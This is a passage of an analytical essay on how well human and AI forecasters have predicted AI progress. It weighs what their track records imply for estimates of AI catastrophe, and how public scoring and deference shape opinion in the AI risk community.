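How accurate forecasters look depends heavily on who picks the questions and when the questions are graded. For example, several groups forecast the best AI score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, which turned out to be about 40%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that the median forecast in a survey for that year was basically right. A group of 15 forecasters was much too high. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows that their median early in 2025 was 65.7%, with half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%.

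In the same survey for 2025, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, higher than the actual 81%. Forecasters were right about a test of AI research skills. Their clearest miss on a test of ability was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggests that some of them thought the test sounded hard and didn't look at the existing trend, and that others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. Someone who graded only the 2025 forecasts for tests of general ability would conclude that forecasters did quite well.

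Company leaders do much worse on another list. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of the "loudest" public predictions, had settled five by September 2026, marking four as wrong and one, the Olympiad gold medal, as right. Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90% of code. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

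Five predictions are too few to judge anyone, and predictions that attract attention are probably less accurate than average. But Todd's more favourable verdict allows company leaders up to three times as long as they predicted, and he chose that allowance after seeing the results. Readers who want to use his rule can check whether it also works for the predictions that leaders are making now.

Grading forecasts early also exaggerates how one-sided the errors were. In October, a grader can often prove that a forecast for the end of 2026 is too low, but has to wait until January to prove that one is too high. Suppose ten forecasts for December are wrong, five too low and five too high, and AI has already passed four of the low ones by October. The grader then finds four forecasts that were too low and none that were too high. Todd's own median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue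 at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, as he says. Early grading can't explain a jump to 94% on FrontierMath, though.

The same forecasters might have been graded differently in the summer of 2025. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) cut the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Within months, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had exceeded Redwood Research's expectations twice in a row. A METR researcher writing in Planned Obsolescence (2026) made forecasts for the year on 14 January, and by February thought those on software already looked "much too conservative". The period of slower progress misled some of these forecasters, even though they follow AI closely.

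### Forecasts of wider economic effects

Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects more accurately than its abilities. Most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Todd agreed, writing in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy slowly, would have predicted the same.

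This success doesn't distinguish the groups much. If the experts gave a 95% chance of no large effect by 2026 and the superforecasters gave 98%, the result shifts the odds toward the superforecasters by only about 3%. The no-change rule also gets this kind of forecast right without any analysis.

We can't yet check the more informative forecasts. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% by 2030. If Amodei is right, the experts who underestimated AI's test scores will have underestimated its economic effects too. Otherwise, their caution about the economy will look justified, even though AI improved much faster than they expected.

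### How much the four XPT outcomes favour the experts

The four AI results in the XPT are the cleanest comparison of superforecasters and experts, because both groups answered the same questions years in advance. A reader can use them to work out how much trust to shift. Suppose one group is the better guide to AI progress, and the reader starts with even odds on which. If the four outcomes are independent, the odds in favour of the experts are

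(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65

The reader should then be 98% sure that the experts are the better guide. But if all four results come from a single surprise about how fast AI would improve, the reader should count it only once. Using each group's average probability, the odds are

24.6/9.7 ≈ 2.5

and the reader should be only 72% sure. Readers who started out 80% confident in the superforecasters would end up giving the experts 94% in the first case and 39% in the second, so some of them would still prefer the superforecasters.

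The outcomes weren't independent, because AI companies improved their systems' mathematics, exam results and reading partly by the same means, such as training larger models on more data. A superforecaster who had learned the MATH result early would surely have raised their forecast for the Olympiad. Allowing for this means multiplying the probabilities each group would have given for each result *after* learning the earlier ones.

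If the MATH and Olympiad results are independent, the two together favour the experts by 2.3 × 3.7, or about 8.6 to 1. But if both groups would have raised their forecast of a gold medal to 30% on hearing the MATH result, the medal doesn't help us choose between them, and the odds from these two results stay at 2.3 to 1.

Treating all four results as one surprise overcorrects, because an AI system could do well on multiple-choice exams and still be unable to write long Olympiad proofs. The superforecasters thought the gold medal much less likely than the QuALITY result, giving them 2.3% and 20.1%. Even if a gold medal guaranteed the other three results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the medal, and the odds would be 8.6/2.3, or 3.7 to 1. If the four results amount to about two independent surprises, the odds are about 8 to 1 (the square root of 65), and the reader should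 be 89% sure.

The true figure is probably nearer the low end, since three of the four outcomes were scores on written tests for the same kind of AI system. The superforecasters may also have shared one view of AI. Both they and the experts estimated when Nick Bostrom would say that artificial general intelligence exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 42% during the tournament, while the spread of the experts' estimates roughly tripled.

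The XPT's data could help narrow the range by showing whether the participants who gave low probabilities on MATH also gave low ones on the other three questions. If they did, the errors probably had a common cause. Future tournaments could also help by asking for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a gold medal if AI reaches a certain score on MATH.

Comparing the groups on LEAP's many questions that depend on different things would help even more. Driverless cars need regulators' approval, for example, and new drugs need years of trials. If the experts are also closer on these, their advantage is more than one lucky guess about how fast AI will improve. They should also do better when AI progress is slow, since anyone who always expects fast progress will beat the superforecasters while AI is speeding up. Someone who understands the technology should sometimes see a slowdown coming.

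The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would multiply the odds in favour of the experts by nine, although it would partly repeat the surprise we've already counted. A no would lower those odds by only about 8%.

These odds only measure how the experts did relative to the superforecasters, and the experts' own forecasts were far off. The experts beat the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, but someone who had said 60% for each of the four outcomes would have beaten the experts by the same margin. The experts still deserve more trust than the superforecasters on how fast AI improves, at least for forecasts made in 2022. That advantage may not apply to their current predictions, because the two groups gave nearly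 the same forecasts in 2026.

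## Whether accuracy about the near term carries over to catastrophe

AI experts forecast AI test scores better than superforecasters did. This is a reason to prefer the experts' 12% estimate of the chance of catastrophe to the superforecasters' 2% only if people who forecast test scores well also forecast catastrophe well. To measure this, the XPT's organisers asked the same people about the next few years and about 2100, so they could later check whether the best short-term forecasters had given higher or lower estimates of the risk.

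### What the XPT found

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with the probabilities they had given for various disasters by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so knowing how accurate participants were did little to help predict how worried they were.

The institute also divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the median risk estimates. The medians did not consistently rise or fall from the least accurate quarter to the most accurate, so there was no consistent sign that the best forecasters thought the dangers underrated or exaggerated.

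Thirty-eight questions aren't many for telling skill from luck. Suppose every event in a tournament is a fair coin toss, and one contestant knows this and always says 50%. A hundred rivals are each off by ten percentage points in a random direction, so they say 40% or 60%. After 38 questions, each rival has a 31% chance of being ahead of the contestant who got every probability right. After 100 questions, the chance is still 14%. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), which simulates contests of this kind, finds that 100 questions are too few to reliably reveal differences in long-run accuracy. Superforecasters earned their title over hundreds of questions and stayed accurate from one year to the next, which is much harder to do by luck.

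The participants were also unusually similar in skill. About half were superforecasters, and the typical participant far outscored the educated public. When everyone in a group forecasts fairly well, luck explains more of the difference between their scores. A test of whether good forecasters worry more than bad ones needs to include bad forecasters.

Suppose skill has a true correlation of 0.3 with worry about AI, and luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores. The correlation between scores and worry would then be about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study would fail to detect this correlation about half the time. It would almost certainly detect a true correlation of 0.6, which would appear as 0.3 in the scores. The XPT result is therefore decent evidence against a strong link between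 skill and worry, but weak evidence against a modest one.

The institute compared short-term accuracy with *beliefs* about catastrophe, because nobody can yet measure accuracy about catastrophe. Suppose the right figure for some risk is 3% and all the skilled forecasters say 3%, while a third of the unskilled ones say 0.3%, a third say 3% and a third say 30%. Both groups have a median of 3%, so the skilled forecasters are no more or less worried overall, yet their skill has transferred perfectly and appears as closer agreement. The XPT result therefore shows that good short-term forecasters don't lean clearly to one side, but not that their skill is useless on long-term questions.

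A single accuracy score also combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. On the AI questions alone, the experts were closer to the truth than the superforecasters, and AI experts were also more worried. Accuracy on those questions might well correlate positively with worry, but the correlation would be based on a handful of related surprises and on two groups that differ in many other ways.

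### What the 2030 questions will add

The next batch of XPT questions will extend the test from about three years to about eight. They cover the arrival of advanced AI, US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force, and the contribution of software to US GDP. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risk.

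*Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2020 research agenda, asked whether people who are well calibrated on shorter-term questions are also well calibrated on long-term ones, which it defined as anything beyond five years. It also suggested running a long study to find out who forecasts well over such periods, then asking the same people about later events. The XPT's participants could become that group. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still listed extending track-record methods to long-term questions as an open problem.

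Some of the 2030 questions are about disasters. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, and also forecast the chance of nuclear attacks that cause many casualties. These events resemble an AI catastrophe more than test scores do, but there will be very few outcomes to check the forecasts against.

We will probably learn almost nothing from how the AI catastrophe question resolves in 2030. Both groups' medians were so low that if no catastrophe happens, the odds that the superforecasters are the better guide will rise by only about 0.3%. Other questions may not help much either. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics and concerned participants examined indicators that resolve by 2030, but these don't explain most of their disagreement about 2100.

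### Being right about speed

Forecasts of AI progress bear on only part of the argument for catastrophe. Suppose we break that argument into three premises: AI progress will be fast, the resulting systems will have dangerous aims, and those systems will succeed in causing a catastrophe. We then give each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| | Fast progress | Dangerous aims | Success in causing catastrophe | Total |
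|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9% |
| Person B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Person B, after adopting A's view of speed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% |

A few years later, progress has been fast and A has the better record. If B adopts only A's figure for speed, B's total triples to 22.5%, moving further from A's own 0.9%. If B instead decides that A is the better forecaster and adopts all three of A's figures, B's total falls to 0.9%. Both are ways of deferring to A's record, but the first gives a total 25 times as high as the second.

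B could also compromise by adopting A's figure for speed and moving part of the way towards A on the other two premises. If B moves a fraction *w* of the distance from 0.5 to 0.1 on each, the total is

0.9 × (0.5 − 0.4*w*)²

This is lower than B's original 7.5% only if *w* is above about 0.53. B would therefore have to move more than halfway to A's views on aims and on success, even though A has no track record on either.

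The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were rather like Person A. They were about as confident as the concerned participants that AI would outperform humans by 2100, so the arrival of very capable AI wouldn't prove them wrong. Most of the dispute must be about what happens once AI is that capable.

A good record on AI abilities may not even carry over to other near-term questions about AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo was right that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and then become agents, and that AI companies would earn enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. His later *AI 2027* has done well on technology,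 but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Nardo's explanation is that people can often forecast AI's abilities by extending a line on a graph, but there's no such line for how voters will react to job losses or whether the US and China will negotiate. Those events could determine whether anyone stops a dangerous AI project. If Nardo is right, someone with a superb record on benchmarks may have no special skill at forecasting them. The failures are a small sample, though, and the score could change depending on which claims a reader counts as political.

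### Why skilled forecasters may struggle with long-term questions

Before the XPT began, some forecasting researchers doubted that tournaments suited existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters get feedback too slowly and that good short-term substitutes for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

Nuño Sempere gives more detailed reasons for doubt in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. He belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety, so he isn't hostile to the method. He points out that people get better at forecasting by making predictions, seeing what happens and adjusting, which they can do hundreds of times with questions about next month but hardly ever with questions about 2060.

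Forecasters may also learn the wrong habits. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for most questions about the next year, but it could mislead over decades, because small changes add up and rare events have time to happen. Those who pick up this habit may not notice where it came from, and so won't know when to drop it. Sempere adds that today's forecasters learned their trade in a period of relatively slow technological change, much as start-ups grew used to low interest rates.

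He gives the example of a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other large catastrophe. As long as none happens, a forecaster who says "almost zero" every year has a better record than one who says 2%. The chance of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the person who ignores the danger will probably look like the better forecaster for most of a career.

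Samotsvety's members expect more transformative change from AI than the XPT's superforecasters did. Both groups have good short-term records, so a reader who wants to defer to good forecasters still has to decide which group to follow.

Some of Sempere's doubts are about the questions themselves. His colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five ways to define human-level AI. Rewards can also bias the answers. If someone offers $1,000 for the best forecast of whether AI will make everyone very rich, participants have a reason to say no, because the prize is worth much less to them if the answer is yes. And a forecast of disaster may lead people to prevent the disaster, which makes a good forecast look like a false alarm.

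Most forecasters are hobbyists, and platforms often reward them for answering many questions, so they spend little time on each one, while a difficult question about AI may take weeks of reading. Sempere also suspects that forecasters aren't considering the correct account of how AI will develop, in which case careful updating won't lead them to it. He notes that observers in general, including Yudkowsky's institute, failed to foresee the rise of large language models.

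Sempere considers asking people both short-term and long-term questions, then giving more weight to the long-term answers of those who were most accurate in the short term. He calls this a "Faustian bargain", because a good short-term record doesn't guarantee a good long-term one. But he thinks it could still be worth doing if the other ways of forming a view are bad enough, and he suspects that following pundits may be worse. He would also combine the forecasts of the best short-term forecasters with the most convincing theoretical views, which means judging the theories as well as the forecasters' records.

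### The record of long-range forecasts

There is little direct evidence on the accuracy of forecasts over decades. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that nobody had shown that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead beyond the obvious. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

Sempere compares this with a later result from a 2023 study, in which experts who forecast slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But the score depends on how often the events happened. If only about 8% of them did, someone who said 8% every time would also score about 0.07. In addition, "no change" is usually a good forecast for slow-moving questions, whereas an AI catastrophe would be a sudden break with the past.

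Arb graded old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, concluded from this and similar work that futurists' record is "fine". Sempere regards that as spin and prefers the audits by Luu, who judged most futurists harshly. Luu found that the relatively accurate ones knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes, while people who applied one big idea to everything did badly even when the idea was right.

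Karnofsky and Luu may differ partly because they have different standards. A writer who gets half of a set of bold claims right has done well compared with random guessing, but badly if the writer sounded sure of all of them. Famous authors also aren't a fair sample of people who think about the future, since a few striking successes may have helped make them famous. Even if Arb's three writers did well at predicting which inventions would arrive, this would only support the idea that people can sometimes foresee technologies decades ahead, not that they can foresee whether those technologies will escape human control.

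### AI forecasters as a test of transfer

AI systems now offer another way to examine how much a short-term record should count. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters on yes-or-no questions. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions about figures such as interest rates and share prices. The other half comes from "market" questions, which the institute takes from prediction platforms. These often need more judgement about one-off events.

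In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

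"Indistinguishable" here means only that the test didn't rule out equal accuracy. The test measured how surprising a system's results would be if it were as accurate as superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind, all too high to reject equality. But a system slightly worse than superforecasters could easily produce the same figures.

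The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024 and the AI systems answer newer questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raised several other objections before the July result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. The superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and without teammates, although they do best in teams. Developers of AI systems now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect. Early leads can also disappear. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, but by April only one did.

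Good Judgment's most relevant objection is that several AI models repeated the current market forecasts when ForecastBench's staff provided them. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market's. A model can score well this way without forecasting anything. It would then have little to offer on the probability of catastrophe, where there's no well-tested market price to copy.

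*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result to ForecastBench from a more direct contest, a Metaculus tournament in which ten professional forecasters and AI systems answered the same questions. The professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points. Individual humans still took the top four places. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks it's close, though he has since worked with an AI forecasting company.

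AI systems may not get much further ahead on ordinary questions. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that for most events people want to predict, as with next month's weather, even a far more intelligent forecaster could improve only a little on a simple rule. Its author studied American football, baseball and film revenues and found that prediction markets barely beat polls and simple statistical models. If this is true in general, someone who understands the world very well will have nearly the same forecasting record as someone who understands it fairly well, even though they may differ greatly in their ability to foresee what advanced AI will do.

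The institute has already asked AI systems about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading models. In September it gave these probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of humanity, shown here with those of LEAP's human experts from May and June:

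| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The models' estimate for 2100 is almost the same as the 12% from the XPT's AI experts in 2022, and nearly six times the superforecasters' 2%. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The median estimate of the risk by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when each model assumed that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model had forecast, so the speed of progress affected the estimates but did not dominate them.

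If these models forecast about as well as superforecasters, this is another case of similar short-term skill going with very different estimates of catastrophic risk. The comparison is imperfect because the four models aren't the specialised systems that lead ForecastBench, had four more years of evidence than the XPT's participants, and may be repeating estimates from their training data.

### Alexander and the treaty

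In July 2026 Scott Alexander tested two start-ups' AI forecasters, FutureSearch and Preseen, for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He first asked them whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. They put the probability at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. Alexander couldn't yet compare the forecasts with the outcome, so he checked whether they agreed with each other. But forecasters who have all learned to start from past medical progress would agree even if that were the wrong place to start.

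Alexander then asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander rejected these estimates, which were awkward for him because his movement had recently put much of its money and energy into achieving such a treaty.

His reason was that the question lay outside what AI forecasters are probably good at. He added that AI experts, including many safety advocates, had beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. He acknowledged that his essay predicted other people would stubbornly ignore AI forecasters, yet he had rejected them "the first time they really challenge my worldview".

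He is right that a good record on elections and wars over the next year is weaker evidence of accuracy about unfamiliar events further away, and he made this general point in the essay before turning to the treaty. But by his own account, he decided that it applied to the treaty after the number gave him an "uh oh" moment. We can't know whether he would also have dismissed an estimate of 60% as beyond what the forecasters could reliably predict.

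His evidence doesn't fit the case very well either. AI experts have beaten superforecasters mainly on how quickly AI improves, whereas a treaty depends heavily on what two governments decide. Superforecasters earned their reputation in geopolitics, where Nardo thinks people with good records on AI are weakest. Alexander's argument would be a better reason to reject a forecast about AI's abilities than one about diplomacy.

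The two subjects are connected, though, because governments might sign a treaty if fast progress frightened them. Suppose the chance of a treaty is 1% if AI improves slowly and 10% if it improves quickly. A forecaster who thinks fast progress is 10% likely will put the chance of a treaty at 1.9%, while someone who thinks it is 60% likely will put it at 6.4%. So a person who trusts AI experts on speed has a reason to raise the forecaster's estimate, perhaps threefold, but not to ignore it. Alexander didn't need to reject the estimate to defend his movement's plans, because a 2% chance of a treaty may be worth a lot of effort if the treaty would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe.

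In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers should find out how this success fades on other kinds. One of these is the conditional forecast, such as how a government policy would affect the risk of a crash if adopted. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary questions. The institute is now testing the systems on a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the results differ, which they can't do with history. The game may therefore provide the first clear measure of how much accuracy forecasters lose when they predict the effects of a choice instead of events.

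Alexander describes AI progress as a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work everywhere else seem to fail. He says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and in September it did. He also cites Todd's long list of other misses. Some experts he consulted deny that there is any anomaly. One in twenty of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 5% chance will happen, so the mathematics result alone is weak evidence of an anomaly. But misses that are nearly all in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck.

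This gives Alexander a better rule than he had in July, because it specifies a subject where forecasters have failed and the direction of their mistakes. Readers can use it to raise forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but no comparable list of failures exists for forecasts of treaties or of whether advanced AI will have dangerous aims, so the rule doesn't help with those.

One way to check whether a reason for not deferring to forecasters is principled is to apply it to a forecast one likes. If AI forecasters can't be trusted on a treaty because the question is too unlike those in their record, the same is true of catastrophe, and someone who fears AI shouldn't cite their 12.3% for 2100. A sceptic who accepts their 1% for the treaty but dismisses the 12.3% has the same problem. Either could avoid it by writing down, before seeing the forecasts, which questions they will defer on and how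 far they will change their own estimates.

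## How scoring reputations changes what people say and check

A reader who decides in advance when to defer will be more consistent, but other people also see who has scored well, and they may change what they say because of it. Critics of public grading worry that a community that keeps score of its members will pay less attention to their reasons. This could happen in four ways:

- People copy a respected forecaster, and listeners mistake the copies for independent opinions.
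- People with a good record keep quiet about ideas that might turn out to be wrong.
- Scores favour people who repeat the consensus.
- Readers who know an author's record don't bother to check the argument.

### How sensible people end up copying one another

A group can copy a mistake even if everyone reasons well and nobody cares about their reputation. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows this with a simple model. People in a line take turns choosing yes or no. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and can see earlier people's choices but not their clues. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

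The first person follows their clue. The second makes the same choice if their own clue agrees, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two both say yes, the third should say yes too, even with a clue that points to no. The first yes makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour. The second might have come from a coin toss, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.25. The third person's clue then halves them:

2 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 1.25

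The odds still favour yes. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have said yes with either clue. So the fourth also says yes with either clue, as does everyone after them, in what is called an *information cascade*.

Suppose yes is the right answer. On average, out of nine such lines, the first two people both say yes in five, both say no in two, and disagree in two. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that the line eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 2/7, or about 29%. For clues that are right with probability *p*, it is

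(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

Someone who ignored everybody else would be wrong 33% of the time, so the thousandth person gains very little from the 999 before them. If 101 people instead revealed their clues and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about three times in 10,000. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of 30 years of research, describes cascades as completely blocking learning.

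Cascades are also fragile. Even if a million people have followed the first two, a new piece of public evidence slightly weaker than one person's clue can make the next person reconsider. The 1992 paper gives a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where the share of farmers growing a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse.

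### How a known expert can make the group worse

When scores are public, everyone knows who the best forecaster is, so a cascade can start sooner. Suppose everyone knows that the first person in the line is right 70% of the time, while the others' clues are still right two times in three. Then everyone after the first person should copy them, and the whole line is right 70% of the time. If the first person is right only 65% of the time, the second person trusts their own clue. Later people can then learn from both choices, and the line ends up right about 76% of the time.

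A leader who was right 90% of the time would be well worth copying. But a group loses most by copying its leader when the leader is only slightly better than everyone else, and the XPT's groups of forecasters had very similar overall accuracy.

The model leaves out much of the debate about AI, where people can explain their reasons and give probabilities instead of a yes or no. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that groups generally reach the right answer if people can choose from a continuous range of actions, because small differences between their choices reveal what each person knows. A precise probability can therefore help prevent a cascade, as long as listeners can tell how much of it comes from the speaker's own reasoning. But choosing whether to work on AI safety is much more like the model's yes-or-no choice.

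### Copying in the AI risk community

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel suggested that "deference cascades" were making people more frightened of AI than they needed to be. He worried most about newcomers, who may not realise how much opinions vary. He also thought Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" essay would have had far less effect if someone else's name had been on it.

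If Garfinkel is right, many readers were reacting to the author. That doesn't make them unreasonable, because someone giving up hope after studying a problem for twenty years is some evidence of danger. The cascade begins when these readers pass on their alarm as if they had assessed the danger themselves.

*The problem of graceful deference* (TsviBT, 2025) gives a first-hand example of unstated deference. In 2016, when people asked TsviBT why he was working on decision theory, he gave a long explanation of how it would help researchers understand advanced AI. He now wishes he had said he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting, and he himself knew mathematics. He thinks such deference contributed to the field putting too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build dangerous AI.

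Wei Dai, who had criticised Yudkowsky's strategy at the time, replied that its faults had seemed obvious. One was the belief that a small team could win a race to build safe AI. He thought people who planned to spend their careers on AI safety could have become experts on strategy instead of deferring. TsviBT answered that any one of these questions could take a whole career, so everyone has to defer on most of them. He had spent years telling newcomers to defer less, and he thinks that when they do defer, they should at least say so.

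TsviBT also thought that in 2025 many people expected artificial general intelligence within a decade only because others did, which made the apparent consensus partly unreal. AI has advanced very quickly since then, so the consensus may well be right. But people who merely repeated a few leading forecasters' dates added no evidence that those dates were correct.

Larsen, who would give superforecasters' views on AI very little weight, has a similar worry about deference in general. He expects that if everyone keeps adjusting their views towards everyone else's, the group will have fewer new ideas and drift into groupthink. Beliefs also get vaguer as they spread, since people who repeat a conclusion rarely know all the reasons for it. He would prefer people to state the conclusions they reach by their own reasoning, even if those are less accurate on average.

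### How scores can reward silence and repetition

Ngo objected that Garfinkel's way of judging a record favours people who say less. Someone who makes 50 bold claims and gets 10% of them wrong leaves critics about five failures to quote, while someone who makes only two claims and is wrong 40% of the time has a 36% chance of leaving none. Another commenter on Garfinkel's post feared that people would stop pursuing speculative ideas if one failure led others to dismiss everything they said afterwards.

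Forecasting tournaments make it harder for people to improve their standing by picking easy questions, because everyone gets the same ones. The Good Judgment Project also allowed for how hard each question was. But tournaments only reward good answers to existing questions, so the first person to notice a danger gets no points for it.

Scoring can also reward people for repeating what others think. Suppose ten forecasters each typically miss the right probability by 20 percentage points, and their errors are independent. This adds a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 to each person's expected Brier score, but only 0.004 to the score of their average forecast. An eleventh person who reports that average will probably get the best score in the group. If that person instead makes their own forecast, and it is as good as the others', the penalty for the average of all eleven falls slightly, to 0.0036, but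 their own rises from 0.004 to 0.04.

A reader who only wants a good number could use the forecast of the eleventh person, who copies the average. Copying does harm when readers count that forecast as new evidence, or when so many people copy the average that few are left to improve it. Ngo describes this as a vicious cycle in which people defer to people who are deferring to others, and those who think of new ideas in public lose influence. Tournaments could discourage copying by rewarding forecasters for how much they improve on the consensus, since the eleventh person would then earn no reward.

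### When readers stop at the name

A reader who trusts an author's good record instead of checking the argument can save a lot of time and lose little accuracy, but the group loses more when many readers do this. Suppose an argument has a flaw that each careful reader has a 10% chance of noticing. If 30 people check it independently, there's a 96% chance that at least one finds the flaw. If 27 of them trust the author and only three check, the chance falls to 27%. Each of the 27 may have made a sensible choice, since one more reader would hardly have changed the odds.

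A bad record can also lead readers to leave a forecaster's arguments unexamined. Ngo complained that posts like Garfinkel's easily turn into a message to trust one person less, because discussions of deference are so closely tied to status. Readers who take only that message from Garfinkel's post will be no more likely to examine Yudkowsky's arguments than the admirers Garfinkel was worried about.

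### Argument without scores has the same problems

One reply to Larsen is that people who reason for themselves can fall into groupthink too. The people around them influence which objections they look for, which assumptions they start from and which evidence they take seriously. This can happen in the AI safety community too. Two friends who have read the same essays may sincerely report independent impressions that repeat all the essays' mistakes.

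People who argue in public also have an audience to please. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that being held accountable "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good", and that it sometimes leads them to conform to the views of whoever will judge them. On a forum, other readers judge comments by voting. Nobody was scoring forecasts in Dai's exchange with TsviBT, but Dai suspected that one of his comments was popular partly because an early strong vote put it in a prominent place on the front page, where people could vote for it without having followed the discussion.

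Without scores, people's reputations depend more on eloquence, confidence and status. Forecasters can't improve a poor Brier score by arguing well, but if nobody scores them, good writers with poor judgement may keep an audience for decades. Getting rid of scores would remove one of the few checks on famous people without making readers any more likely to check arguments.

### Grading people on results or on reasoning

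The Good Judgment Project ran an experiment on how forecasters behave when they are held accountable for their results or their reasoning. From August 2014 to June 2015, it asked 1,850 volunteers up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone in the main experiment took a 90-minute forecasting course. The project then randomly assigned them to three groups. It graded one group on accuracy, one on reasoning and one on both equally.

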